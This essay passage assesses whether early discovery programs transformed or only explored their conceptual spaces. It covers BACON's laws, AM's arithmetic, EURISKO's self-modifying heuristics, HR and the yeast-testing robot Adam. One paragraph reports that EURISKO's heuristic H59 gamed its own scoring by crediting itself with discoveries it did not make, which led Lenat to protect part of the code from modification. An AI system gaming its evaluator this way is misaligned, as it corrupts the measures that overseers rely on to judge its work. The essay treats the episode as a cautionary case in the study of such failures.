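where m is mass, t is starting temperature and c is specific heat. If c is 1 for water and 0.033 for mercury, equal masses at 80 and 20 degrees give (80 + 0.66) / 1.033, or about 78. Bradshaw and colleagues mention in a footnote that BACON.4's published derivation was incomplete and that the correct one came from BACON.5. Langley, Bradshaw and Simon (1981), in *BACON.5*, list the law among that version's rediscoveries.

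### A new concept or a prepared slot?

People told the program which quantities to vary and which to measure, and they supplied the masses, the temperatures and the names of the liquids. They also wrote the rule for attaching numbers to names. BACON.5 also had a rule that assumed two objects with the same kinds of properties play symmetrical roles in a law. The program itself found that this experiment required a number for each liquid, calculated those numbers and determined where they belonged in the formula.

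This arguably enlarged the space. No formula in masses and temperatures alone can predict the result for every pair of liquids, so a program confined to such formulas would be in what Wiggins calls conceptual uninspiration. Adding specific heat makes a correct formula possible. Simon and colleagues distinguish terms like D³/P², which the program calculates directly from observations, from terms like mass, which it has to postulate. They think postulated terms make a law more explanatory, and point out that such terms can also reduce the number of values it needs. For n blocks that push each other apart in pairs, a table of acceleration ratios needs n² entries, while a list of masses needs only n.

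However, the program already had the rule for postulating such terms before the run. The rule produced conductance for wires, density for metals and refractive index for transparent materials, each time by attaching a number to a name. When a property depends on several names at once, such as the friction between two surfaces, BACON.5 ties the number to the combination. Specific heat was therefore a kind of term that the program could already create. The program had no label for it, and the programmers did not know in advance that every run would use such a term, but any law with such a coefficient already belonged to the space that BACON's rules defined.

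Black distinguished the quantity of heat in a body from its intensity, which is what a thermometer measures, but BACON was not given this distinction. Bradshaw and colleagues sketched a version, which they had not yet built, that would start with it. Its programmers would tell it that heat and heat capacity add up when bodies combine, and that temperature is heat divided by heat capacity. This version would need almost no search, and Bradshaw and colleagues remark that it becomes hard to see why able scientists had so much trouble. Without this information, BACON found a coefficient that made the formula fit, but it had no concept of heat as something that passes from one body to another and is conserved.

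In chemistry, BACON.4 looks for common divisors. From the values 0.0446 for hydrogen, 0.715 for oxygen and 0.625 for nitrogen, it obtains the ratios 1, 16 and 14, which are the elements' relative atomic weights. It also finds that water contains two units of hydrogen for each unit of oxygen. Yet Simon and colleagues denied that it had discovered the atomic theory of how water forms. They suggested that a program with an atomic theory would need some internal representation of atoms and operations that rearrange them into molecules. If BACON.4 had added those during a run, that would have been a much better candidate for transformational creativity than adding another coefficient.

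Boden concluded in 1998 that BACON is exploratory and cannot make new types of discovery. Its programmers had carefully prepared the heuristics and arranged the data to suit them. She added that even the idea that there might be a linear mathematical relation to find was once a huge creative leap, and this idea was built into BACON from the start. Her verdict still stands, but intrinsic properties show that a program can introduce a useful scientific term that nobody entered, without changing any of its rules.

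### The dispute over prepared data

Someone had to choose distance and period as the variables before BACON could relate them. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) call this kind of work high-level perception, which means making sense of complex information by organising it under concepts. They argue that BACON is a flawed model of discovery because it leaves this work out. They also reject the defence that a separate module could supply the representations, since they think perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought. In a passage that Harkness reproduces in *Salient Sentence Summary*, they point out that Kepler had many varieties of data and many ways to interpret them, whereas BACON has only "hand-picked, pre-structured data".

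The sociologist Harry Collins made a similar objection in 2026 in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He says BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted Kepler's laws, whereas Kepler had to separate data from noise and settle what counted as a result. Collins accepts that computers can make new discoveries, including some that people could never make, in closed spaces, where the data are clean or the rules are fixed. His objection concerns the work of creating those conditions.

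The published examples give critics some support. Langley and colleagues calculated the currents in their battery example from Ohm's law itself. The historian and philosopher of science Albrecht Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, looked closely at two other cases. To demonstrate Kepler's law, BACON.1's authors invented three planets with distances 1, 4 and 9 and periods 1, 8 and 27. Heeffer notes that another formula fits them perfectly:

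P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10

He suspects that BACON.1 missed it because its rules were set up to find Kepler's law. But three points can't show which formula is correct, because a formula of this type can be fitted to any three planets at different distances. A fourth planet at distance 16 would have distinguished the two, since Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and Heeffer's formula gives 69. Simon and colleagues' example for BACON.4 has six planets, so this objection applies only to the earlier demonstration.

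Heeffer's other case is more damaging. When light passes from air into water, the sine of its angle to the vertical changes by a fixed ratio. BACON.4 rediscovered this law, but its programmers had supplied the sines instead of the angles. Heeffer used the table in Ptolemy's *Optics*, the main authority for centuries. For rays entering water at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, it lists refracted angles of 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 degrees. Each increase is half a degree smaller than the last, all the way up to 80 degrees, so a quadratic fits the table exactly. Heeffer argues that an early version of BACON.5, which could fit polynomials, should have found the quadratic and not the sine law.

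The neat pattern probably came from the way the table was made, not from the light. Babylonian astronomers had long built tables from steadily shrinking steps, and Heeffer thinks the same practice shaped Ptolemy's figures. Kepler used a nearly identical table by the medieval scholar Witelo. He noticed the regular steps, concluded that Witelo had adjusted his measurements, and trusted his own calculations more. Doubting the data was part of the scientific work in this case, because a program that accepted the table would have found a wrong law that fit it very well.

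Simon and colleagues had already limited their claim to the step from data to law. They listed gathering data, designing experiments and inventing instruments as separate scientific activities that BACON does not perform. They said no formal test could settle the charge that the programmers had built in the answers. One could only inspect the program for assumptions that served a particular discovery, and they judged BACON reasonably free of these.

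The best evidence from BACON's developers is that the same rules work on different problems. Bradshaw and colleagues report that they developed the early versions mainly on the laws of Kepler, Ohm and refraction, without Black's law in mind. Langley, in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, also reports that the program can discover that a variable is irrelevant and ignore it. BACON therefore does a small part of the selection that the critics describe, although people still have to supply the variables it selects from.

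History also suggests that finding a law in existing data can be hard. The measurements that Black reinterpreted were 25 to 35 years old. In 1884 Johann Balmer, a schoolteacher, learned from a lecture about the four known lines in the hydrogen spectrum. He worked out a formula for their wavelengths and correctly predicted further lines, some thirty years before Niels Bohr supplied a theory. Other people had selected and measured Balmer's data, but his formula was still a discovery.

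Qin and Simon tested the same step on people in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990). They gave 14 participants the distances and periods of the planets without saying what the numbers were, and recorded them as they looked for a law. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. This shows that people can find the law from the numbers alone, which supports the claim that BACON models something people can do. It doesn't answer Chalmers and colleagues, because Qin and Simon had also chosen the two relevant variables for their participants.

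It also does not show how Kepler found the law. Heeffer describes Kepler as looking for geometrical and musical proportions in the heavens and then comparing them with observations. By Kepler's own account, he conceived the law on 8 March 1618, rejected it after a miscalculation and returned to it on 15 May. Heeffer concludes that Kepler did not work upwards from the data, but he also admits that nobody knows exactly how the idea came to Kepler, so the evidence about this particular law does not fully support his conclusion.

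### Equation finding in 2025

Later programs search much larger spaces. Miller and Banerjee compared PySR with a modern reconstruction of BACON, which they call BACON.7. PySR performs symbolic regression, the search for a formula whose form is not fixed in advance. It is an evolutionary program, although Miller and Banerjee describe it as a neural network. It keeps a population of formulas, alters and recombines them, and favours those that are accurate without being too long. The user chooses the variables and the permitted operators. According to Miller and Banerjee, PySR can handle discontinuities and differential equations, which BACON cannot.

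BACON's method still did well on small tables when Miller and Banerjee compared BACON.7 with PySR. Both programs received 27 measurements that followed the ideal gas law, with random noise added. PySR's formulas were closer to the noisy measurements, but BACON.7's were about ten times more accurate on the true values. For a version of Ohm's law, PySR found the correct form only when there was no noise, but it did better than BACON.7 on Black's law. Miller and Banerjee counted a success if BACON.7 found the right form under any one combination of settings, or if the form appeared anywhere in PySR's list of results. A scientist facing an unknown law could not apply this standard, because it requires knowing the answer.

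Another of their tests shows how much the result depends on what people supply. The problem was to find a formula related to how many people, on average, must enter a room before two share a birthday, if the year has n days. Miller and Banerjee gave their version of BACON.6 the general form of the answer and left it to find the coefficients, while PySR had to find the form as well. BACON.6's error was about 7,000 times smaller. They credit BACON's heuristics, but the form they supplied is a more likely reason. Before the run, the researchers themselves also enlarged PySR's space for this problem by adding powers to its permitted operators.

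BACON.7 does change one of its own standards. If it finds no relation between two variables, it loosens its tolerance for error and tries again, repeatedly if necessary. In Wiggins's terms, this changes E but not the space of formulas. Miller and Banerjee note that the program will therefore find some relation in every set of data. This helps when noise hides a law, but the program will also report a law where none exists.

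### The four questions applied to BACON

BACON starts a run with its variables, its ways of forming new terms, its search heuristics and its test for constancy. The original versions keep all of these rules during the run, while the table grows as the program adds columns and attaches numbers to names. Langley and his colleagues made the larger changes between versions, adding intrinsic properties, common divisors, polynomials and symmetry, so any credit for enlarging the space is theirs.

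BACON therefore reached its valued results, from Kepler's law to Black's, by exploring under fixed rules. In 1981 Simon and colleagues wrote that BACON.4 had discovered nothing new to science, though Boden later made an exception for its version of Black's law.

Someone could still define the space more narrowly, to include only formulas in the measured quantities. Specific heat would then be an R-transformation with a valuable result that the old formulas could not have produced. But so would conductance, density and every other number that BACON attaches to a name, and the program would follow the same rule its programmers wrote each time.

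## AM and EURISKO: defining new concepts and changing the heuristics

*AM*, Lenat's (1976) doctoral thesis at Stanford, describes a program that proposes mathematical concepts, looks for examples of them and makes conjectures about how they relate. Unlike BACON, which looks for a law that fits a table of measurements, AM has no data and no problem to solve. It cannot prove anything, and no result completes its task, so a run ends when the computer runs out of memory. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, also applied this approach to its own heuristics. Boden classed both programs as transformational.

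### AM's concepts, heuristics and agenda

Lenat gave AM 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, such as set, list, union, equality and the composition of two operations. They did not include numbers. Each concept is a record with about two dozen slots for its definition, examples, generalisations, estimated worth and so on. Most slots start empty, and AM works by filling them. In doing so, it may create a new concept, which has its own record and slots to fill.

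About 250 heuristics guide AM. Some are for suggesting what to do next, some for filling a slot, and others for rating how interesting a concept is. When an operation turns members of a set A into members of an ordered set B, one heuristic has AM study the members of A whose results lie at either extreme of B. For example, if the operation lists a number's divisors and AM orders the lists by length, one extreme gives the primes and the other gives numbers with unusually many divisors.

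AM keeps its possible tasks on an agenda, with the reasons for each and a priority calculated from them. It takes the top task, works on it for up to about half a minute, adds any new tasks that its heuristics generate, and returns to the agenda. When Lenat made AM choose at random among the top 20 tasks, its major discoveries took about three times as long. In a harsher test, AM became at least a hundred times slower when he gave all the starting concepts the same worth, kept every task however poor, and let it choose from the whole agenda.

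AM's heuristics propose every step of its search, so removing one narrows the search, and without any the program would have nothing to do. In a chess program, by contrast, the rules of the game fix the legal moves and heuristics discard the bad ones, so removing a heuristic widens the search. AM has no separate list of legal moves, so the same heuristics determine both which concepts it can form and how it reaches them. This makes it hard to separate Wiggins's R, the rules of membership, from T, the searcher's method.

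### From equality to numbers

In the run that Lenat documented task by task, AM mostly gathers examples of sets, lists and operations on them during the first 40 tasks. It then looks for pairs of equal structures. One heuristic yields two examples and 151 failures, and this result triggers another heuristic that has AM look for a weaker version of equality.

AM defines two lists as equal if their first elements are equal and the rest of each list is equal too. The program weakens this definition by deleting the condition on first elements. The new definition steps through both lists and checks only whether they end together, so any two lists of the same length satisfy it. Lenat named the new concept "Same-size".

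The next task uses an operation called CANONIZE. It takes a loose comparison and a strict one, and looks for a way of converting structures, F, such that

x and y are the same size exactly when F(x) and F(y) are equal.

AM finds F in three steps:

1. It compares the two definitions and finds that equality makes one extra check, on whether the elements match.
2. It looks for a change to the structures that makes this check succeed every time. Lenat had written a special piece of knowledge for this step. The symbol T equals itself, so AM can replace every element with T.
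3. It tests which kind of structure F should produce. Adding another copy of an element affects whether two structures are the same size, but rearranging the elements does not. A structure in which repeats count and order does not is called a bag, and bags were among the starting concepts.

F therefore turns every list of four elements, such as (A, C, Q, Q), into the bag (T T T T). AM defines the set of all bags that contain only T's. Lenat renamed this set "Numbers" and F "Size". He also switched on a routine that printed each bag of T's as an ordinary number.

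Following another heuristic, AM restricted old operations to the new set. Joining (T T) and (T T T) gave (T T T T T), and Lenat named this operation addition. Taking one bag away from another became subtraction. To multiply two by three, AM copied (T T T) once for each T in (T T) and joined the copies, giving six T's. It later reached multiplication in three other ways, and it raised the concept's worth because of the coincidence.

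All of this depended on one starting concept, equality. When Lenat deleted it before a run, AM never rediscovered it or found numbers. Instead, AM explored different kinds of lists and sets, and Lenat found the results boring.

### From numbers to primes and Goldbach's conjecture

AM can also invert an operation. The inverse of multiplication lists every bag of numbers greater than 1 that multiply to a given number. For 12, these are (12), (2 6), (3 4) and (2 2 3). From this, AM builds an operation that finds a number's divisors, and then groups numbers by how many divisors they have. It finds no number without divisors, and only the number 1 with exactly one. Numbers with two divisors are the primes. All its examples with three divisors are perfect squares, and AM conjectures that a number has two divisors exactly when its square has three. For example, 5 has two divisors (1 and 5), and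 25 has three (1, 5 and 25).

AM then returns to the lists of products. Each list in its examples contains exactly one bag made up only of primes, such as (2 2 3) for 12. Lenat labelled this conjecture the unique factorization theorem.

Next, AM does the same with addition. The inverse of addition lists every bag of numbers with a given sum, and for even numbers the list always seems to include a bag of primes. Lenat named this Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. But no task in his listing of the run limits the bags to two primes, and without that limit the statement is trivial, because every even number is a sum of twos. Lenat's summary of AM's results does mention two primes, so either the listing leaves out a step or he read more into the result than AM had found.

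### Lenat's tally

Lenat graded AM's concepts himself. A draft of the thesis's evaluation chapter, *Evaluating AM*, survives in a file dated 29 June 1976. The final thesis, dated July, gives much higher figures than the draft.

| | Draft | Final thesis |
|---|---|---|
| New concepts | About 100 | 200 |
| Acceptable | At least 50 | About 130 |
| Significant (also counted as acceptable) | About 12 | About 24 |
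| Worthless | 50 | 60 to 70 |
| Overall level | High-school student | Undergraduate in mathematics |

"Acceptable" means that a mathematician might have considered the concept, and "significant" that it was useful or already well known. The significant share is about 12 per cent in both versions, but the acceptable share rises from about half to about two thirds. The final thesis still says that half of AM's adventures were poorly grounded, which fits the draft's figures better than its own. Elsewhere, Lenat estimates 25 winning concepts, 100 acceptable ones and 60 losers. These total 185, exactly the difference between the 115 concepts at the start and the 300 at the end. The larger total is therefore plausible, but the grades still rest on Lenat's judgement of his own program.

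AM's worthless concepts included the set of even primes, whose only member is 2. Another was an operation that tested whether two sets were equal and inserted the answer, "true" or "false", into a third set. AM also repeatedly composed the composition operation with itself, until Lenat added a heuristic against such repetition. In both versions, Lenat counts two moments of insight and about twenty times as many moments of "stupid misdirection".

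The two insights were new to Lenat. The first was the set of numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number. For example, 12 has six divisors, and no number below it has more than four. AM found a regularity in their prime factors and Lenat worked out a theory of them by hand, but he later learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915. The second came after Lenat had added concepts from plane geometry. AM found that any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles, each measuring 0, 1 or a prime number of degrees. This follows from Goldbach's conjecture, because every angle is within one degree of an even number of degrees.

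Lenat thought both lines of work unpromising while AM was pursuing them, which is some evidence that AM's ratings of interest did not merely reflect his own tastes. The importance of the two lines of work is more doubtful. The draft describes a couple of AM's ideas as new to mankind "although of questionable interest", a qualification the final version drops. But the introduction to the thesis says that AM found no mathematics new to mankind purely on its own.

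### Did AM transform its conceptual space?

The difference between BACON and AM gives Boden's classification some support. BACON completed a law by introducing specific heat, whereas AM could define addition, divisors and primes only after it had introduced numbers. But a system can reuse its products without changing its rules. For example, English grammar lets a speaker put one clause inside another, and the longer sentence still follows the same rules.

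Ken Haase studied AM while building his own discovery program, Cyrano, at MIT. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he reports that AM used its most important step, CANONIZE, only once and could hardly have used it again. CANONIZE recognised only a few simple differences between lists, such as a changed order or an added element, and a bag of identical T's has no further structure of this kind. In Haase's view, a discovery program stalls unless it can feed its new concepts back into the process that formed them.

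Haase also objected that AM had not formed the concept of number. It had tokens, and Lenat's label connected each token with all the collections of that size. This objection is weaker, since AM's operations on the tokens obey arithmetic whatever anyone calls them. Haase conceded that it might seem merely philosophical, and put more weight on the failure to reuse CANONIZE.

In Cyrano, Haase replaced CANONIZE with a procedure that creates the classes themselves, such as the class of all lists with five elements. Operations carry over to the new classes, so appending one list to another becomes addition. Cyrano can then in principle group the classes again. Haase hoped this would lead it from numbers to modular arithmetic, which treats numbers with the same remainder as equal, as a clock does with hours. In 1987 this was still a hope, and he did not yet have a good way to discard useless classes.

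In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna found gaps between Lenat's description of AM and the program itself, which made it hard to judge how much the general heuristics had achieved. In his thesis, for example, Lenat says AM received no help in its best run, but the listing shows that the user gave it efficient methods for finding square roots, factorisations and divisors. He presents the heuristics as separate rules, but says elsewhere that many were so interwoven in the code that he could not measure what each contributed.

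Lenat's appendix contradicts his account of the run on how AM adds. In the run, joining two bags of T's adds their sizes, so (T T) and (T T T) give five T's. The definition and the procedure in the appendix both give three, because they keep the larger count of each element. Someone who rebuilt AM from the appendix would get an operation that picks the larger of two numbers.

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, explained AM's results by how it represented its concepts. AM stored each definition as a short program in LISP, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) gives the example of "set of sets", whose LISP definition checks that something is a set and that each of its elements is a set. If AM replaces "set" with "list" throughout, it gets "list of lists", which is also a sensible concept. Small changes to short LISP programs often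 gave useful mathematics, so AM did not need to understand what it was changing.

AM succeeded while its concepts had short definitions, but declined as it built concepts on top of other concepts. The definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to them seldom produced anything useful. Lenat wrote that AM had been searching the space of small LISP programs, and that seen this way its success looked "much more like a fluke". He also conceded that its discovery of arithmetic meant little, because it already had bags, which are a natural way to represent numbers.

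AM began with a set of concepts, heuristics, ways of editing LISP definitions and rules for rating interest. As it ran, it added concepts and changed their ratings, but it produced no powerful new heuristics. The program chose the steps, but Lenat had written CANONIZE, and he supplied the efficient methods and the names. AM's valued results were in elementary arithmetic and number theory, and the run without equality shows that they depended on AM reaching the concept of number.

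If AM's conceptual space contains only sets, lists and operations on them, then adding the concept of number was an R-transformation. If the space contains everything AM's heuristics could build from the starting concepts, then AM only explored it. The second description is better because it comes from the program's own rules, and under it Boden's verdict on AM is too generous.

### How EURISKO rewrote its heuristics

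Lenat blamed AM's decline on its fixed heuristics, which suited sets better than the fields it moved into. He expected to fix this easily by treating heuristics as another kind of concept and having the program apply its heuristics to each other. For years the results were terrible. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, many of which were more than a page of LISP, and small changes to code that long usually broke it.

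Over about six years, Lenat divided these passages among dozens of smaller slots. One slot holds a quick test of whether a heuristic might be relevant, another holds a more careful test, and others hold the instructions for defining concepts, making conjectures or printing a message. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then began to produce sensible new heuristics, as they had produced sensible concepts in AM.

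In one case Lenat describes in detail, a heuristic called H12 had often been successful, so EURISKO applied another heuristic to generalise it, changing an "and" to an "or" in H12's quick test. The new version passed the quick test more often but was relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace "and" with "or" in a test, and another was never to generalise a quick test. Most of these rules were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the first and a variant of the second.

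EURISKO also added new kinds of slot, on average one for every seven new heuristics. In its work on chip design, the slot for a device's parts sometimes held hundreds of entries. A heuristic detected this, and EURISKO replaced the slot with separate ones for gates, wires and different types of region. The change gave later heuristics smaller and more uniform pieces to work on, though it did not make any new device possible.

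A program that can rewrite its heuristics may also corrupt the way it judges them. One of EURISKO's new heuristics, H59, quickly rose to a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the heuristics could alter any safeguard he wrote, he put a small part of the code where they could not modify it. In Wiggins's terms, H59 scored well on E, the rules of value, without producing anything valuable. Present-day agents that rewrite their own code also need an evaluator they cannot modify.

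In elementary mathematics, EURISKO started with AM's concepts and 50 heuristics that covered most of what AM's heuristics had done. Lenat had condensed them with Herbert Simon and the mathematician Woody Bledsoe. After about 500 hours, EURISKO had considered another thousand concepts and rated 200 as interesting, and people later confirmed this judgement. The 200 included 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot. One of the heuristics is that if a program needs the inverse of an operation even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to calculate it. This is sound advice about computing, but EURISKO found no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

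### Fleets and chips

EURISKO's best-known result came from the *Traveller* Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, a war game in which each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. More than a hundred pages of rules governed weapons, armour, fuel and cost. A ship had about 50 features with roughly ten possible values each, which gives about 10⁵⁰ possible designs.

Lenat added 146 concepts from the game by hand and supplied a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, discarded illegal designs and simulated battles between the rest. It compared winners with losers, proposed rules that might explain the difference, and tested them against earlier battles or new fleets. It then used the surviving rules to guide further changes. The most general of these was that the best choice is usually near an extreme but not at it.

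The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. Most opponents had about 20 large ships. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left EURISKO with 81 ships and its opponent with 15, and after the fourth it led by 46 to 1. EURISKO had also found a small defensive ship by accident, when a lifeboat in a losing fleet proved impossible to hit. Lenat won the 1981 tournament with this fleet, though nobody on the project had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 he won again with a new fleet of fast, unarmoured ships.

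Many of EURISKO's ideas exploited loopholes in the game's rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Such tricks worked in the game, but Lenat acknowledged that they were no use to a real navy.

Regular human selection was part of EURISKO's method. The program used 1,300 hours of computer time, and about every 12 hours Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He wrote that neither he nor EURISKO could have won alone, and gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40, though this split is a guess.

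In chip design, EURISKO looked for devices that engineers could stack in three dimensions. It first worked with materials, electric fields and moving charges, and quickly rediscovered several standard components. James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer, decided this level of description was too low. The team switched to describing the paths along which current could flow, and Gibbons expected to find a way to build any interesting design. Using heuristics that favoured symmetry, EURISKO then found a simple device that simultaneously computes OR (true if at least one input is true) and NAND (true unless both inputs are true).

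Lenat's 1983 paper mentions neither a patent nor a patent application for this device, though people sometimes describe it as patented. A patent would show only that an examiner considered the device new, not whether EURISKO had changed any rules to find it.

### Which rules EURISKO changed

At the start of a run, EURISKO had its heuristics, its kinds of slot, its methods for editing them and a description of the field, such as the rules of the game. It could change everything except the description of the field. In principle it could even rewrite its main control loop, but Lenat reports that this always caused bugs.

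EURISKO proposed most of the changes to its heuristics, and Lenat regularly reviewed them and decided which to keep. He also divided the heuristics into small slots, which allowed the other changes to work. In chip design, Gibbons and the team made the largest change to the space when they switched from moving charges to current paths.

The new heuristics changed how EURISKO searched for fleets, which makes them a T-transformation, but they did not change which fleets were legal. The winning design differed from what human players usually built, but it obeyed every rule of the tournament, so it was in the space from the beginning. Likewise, the chip device was already in the space that people defined when they chose the language of current paths. If the space consists of heuristics instead of fleets, EURISKO did add new members, but it built them with editing methods it already had.

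The new heuristics' contribution to the results is also uncertain. Lenat reports no comparison in which EURISKO designed fleets using only its original heuristics, and it found the unhittable ship by luck. The best evidence comes from another experiment, in which EURISKO simulated the evolution of animals. Random mutation made almost no progress, while mutation guided by heuristics progressed quickly. The heuristics made related changes, such as thicker fur and a thicker layer of fat, more likely to appear together. Boden's verdict therefore holds for EURISKO only if a change of search method counts as transformation, and even then Lenat deserves some of the credit.

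### HR's theories about theories

In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Simon Colton took on AM's task with a program called HR, named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan. HR builds concepts with a small set of general rules, such as combining two definitions or counting the objects that satisfy one. It makes conjectures from examples, as AM did, but it can also pass them to other programs that look for proofs and counterexamples, so its results depend less on a person interpreting them generously.

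One of HR's concepts was the refactorable number, which is divisible by the number of its own divisors. The number 9 qualifies because it has three divisors and is divisible by 3. Colton later learned that mathematicians had published the same concept in 1990. As with AM's highly divisible numbers, the program had produced a concept that specialists had already considered worth defining.

Colton also had HR form theories about theories, by giving it the concepts and conjectures from one run, instead of numbers, as the objects of a second. The subject matter changed, but HR built its concepts with the same rules in both runs. To transform its conceptual space, it would have had to use what it learned about its theories to change those rules.

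## Robot scientists and laboratory agents: testing hypotheses by experiment

AM and EURISKO relied on Lenat's rules, or on Lenat himself, to decide which of their ideas were any good. A robot scientist uses experiments to do much of this judging. It forms a hypothesis, chooses an experiment to test it, runs the experiment with laboratory machines and uses the result to decide what to try next. Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University built the best-known one, Adam, to study the genes of baker's yeast. According to Discover, Adam was the first machine to both form hypotheses and confirm them by experiment.

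### From an orphan enzyme to a growth curve

Most chemical reactions in a cell need an enzyme, a protein that speeds up the reaction, and genes carry the instructions for making enzymes. Biologists may know that yeast carries out a reaction, and so must have an enzyme for it, without knowing which of its roughly 6,000 genes codes for that enzyme. King's group called such enzymes "locally orphan" and used Adam to look for their genes.

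Adam started with a model of yeast metabolism in the logic programming language Prolog. The model covered about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites, the small molecules that reactions use up and produce. As *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* explains, Adam combined this model with a database of genes and standard programs for comparing sequences. If a gene in another organism codes for an enzyme and a yeast gene closely resembles it, Adam can propose that the yeast gene codes for the same enzyme. It then deduces a testable prediction that adding a certain metabolite should affect the growth of yeast that lacks the gene.

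Some experiments are more informative than others. Suppose a yeast cell turns A into B with one enzyme and B into C with another, and cannot grow without C. A strain that lacks a certain gene has stopped growing, and the gene might code for either enzyme. Adding C restores growth in both cases, so it does not show which enzyme is missing. Adding B restores growth only if the first enzyme is missing, because the cell can still turn B into C. Adding B is therefore the better experiment, unless another test could identify the missing enzyme at a lower cost.

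King's group had automated this kind of choice in 2004, on the pathway by which yeast makes the aromatic amino acids. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* describes the aim as minimising the total cost of matching genes to enzymes. The review calls the 2004 robot Adam, although the group commissioned Adam only at the end of 2005. The experiments the 2004 system chose cost about a third as much as always picking the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as picking at random. Its choices were about as good as people's. But the task was to reconstruct parts of a pathway the group already understood, so the system discovered nothing new to biology.

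Adam applied the method to questions whose answers its builders did not know. Its robot arms fetched yeast strains, each missing one gene, from a freezer. Adam grew these strains alongside normal yeast, with and without added metabolites. At full capacity, instruments measured the cloudiness of each culture at least once every half hour for up to five days, which gave a growth curve. Software then compared the curves to determine which hypotheses they supported. *Representation of research hypotheses* puts Adam's capacity at about 1,000 new experiments and more than 200,000 observations a day. A cycle needed no human intervention except from a technician who restocked supplies, removed waste and dealt with faults.

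### Twenty hypotheses of one form

In *The Automation of Science*, King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) reported that the robot Adam tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 orphan enzymes. It made 6,657,024 measurements, which formed 26,495 growth curves. For each hypothesis, the software checked how well it could tell the altered strain from normal yeast by their responses to metabolites. It then estimated how often it would do as well with the labels shuffled.

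Eighteen of the 20 hypotheses passed the usual threshold, a probability below 5 per cent. The group then searched the literature and found strong earlier evidence for five of the 18. Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. Another of the 18 was doubtful, because the gene's known function could by itself explain the change in growth. The growth data supported the remaining 12, which had no earlier evidence. For eight of these the estimated probability was below one in a thousand, so chance is an unlikely explanation for most of the results.

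The doubtful case shows why growth is only indirect evidence. Deleting a gene can affect growth for many reasons, and a tiny probability is not enough to tell which one applies. King and colleagues therefore tested one group of hypotheses by hand. Adam had proposed three genes for an enzyme that yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. The researchers purified the three proteins, and all three catalysed the reaction. One of the genes was already in the literature, but the other two were new, and the finding may settle a 50-year-old puzzle.

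Some of Adam's results were thus H-creative, or new to history, but all of them had the form "this gene codes for this enzyme". With 6,000 genes and 13 enzymes, there are about 78,000 such statements, and anyone could have listed them before Adam ran. A statement of this form cannot express that an enzyme needs parts from two genes, or that yeast relies on a reaction missing from the model. In Wiggins's terms, R allowed gene–enzyme pairs, T was the sequence comparison and the choice of experiments, and E was the test on growth. Confirmed pairs filled gaps in the model but left R unchanged, so Adam's creativity was exploratory.

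King and colleagues anticipated the complaint that Adam's knowledge was already implicit in their set-up of the problem. They traced it to Ada Lovelace, who wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions to originate anything". They conceded that Adam's discoveries were modest but denied that they were trivial. Their reply is right, though limited. All 78,000 statements were implicit in the set-up, but most of them are false, and no one could tell from the set-up which were true, so Adam had to grow yeast to find out. An exploratory program in an experimental science can therefore learn things that its makers could not have deduced from its rules.

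People supplied those rules. According to the University of Cambridge, Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir helped build the metabolic model and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions. They also worked out why biologists had missed these genes. Some of the genes had near-duplicates that could partly do the same job, and some of the enzymes catalysed more than one reaction. Adam's hypotheses could not express this explanation, so if anyone in the project went beyond Adam's conceptual space, it was the biologists.

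King's later robots kept the division of labour. Eve, which looks for drugs, learns from early results how a molecule's structure relates to its effect, and uses this to choose which compounds in a chemical library to test next instead of testing them all. It thus changes its method during the run while searching a fixed library. *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* credits Eve with new drug candidates against *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the parasites that cause malaria. Genesis, which King's group has been developing at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, is designed to have 1,000 small computer-controlled bioreactors, enough for about a thousand cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day. Its task is to improve a model of the cell with thousands of interacting parts. Revising such a model could have wider consequences than filling in one missing gene, though the language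 in which people write the model still limits the possible revisions.

### Hypotheses in ordinary language

A large language model can propose a mechanism, a drug or an experiment in ordinary sentences, so nobody has to fix the form of its hypotheses. This makes its conceptual space much wider than Adam's and much harder to describe.

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. A scientist enters a research goal, and agents running on Google's Gemini model write hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in a tournament to decide which to develop. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA, which spread with the help of viruses, reach so many species of bacteria. The system's leading suggestion was that they pick up tails from many different viruses. Penadés's team had already found this by experiment but had not yet published it,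 so the idea was not H-creative. Penadés said that the parts of the idea had all been published separately and that the system had put them together, which would make the result combinational.

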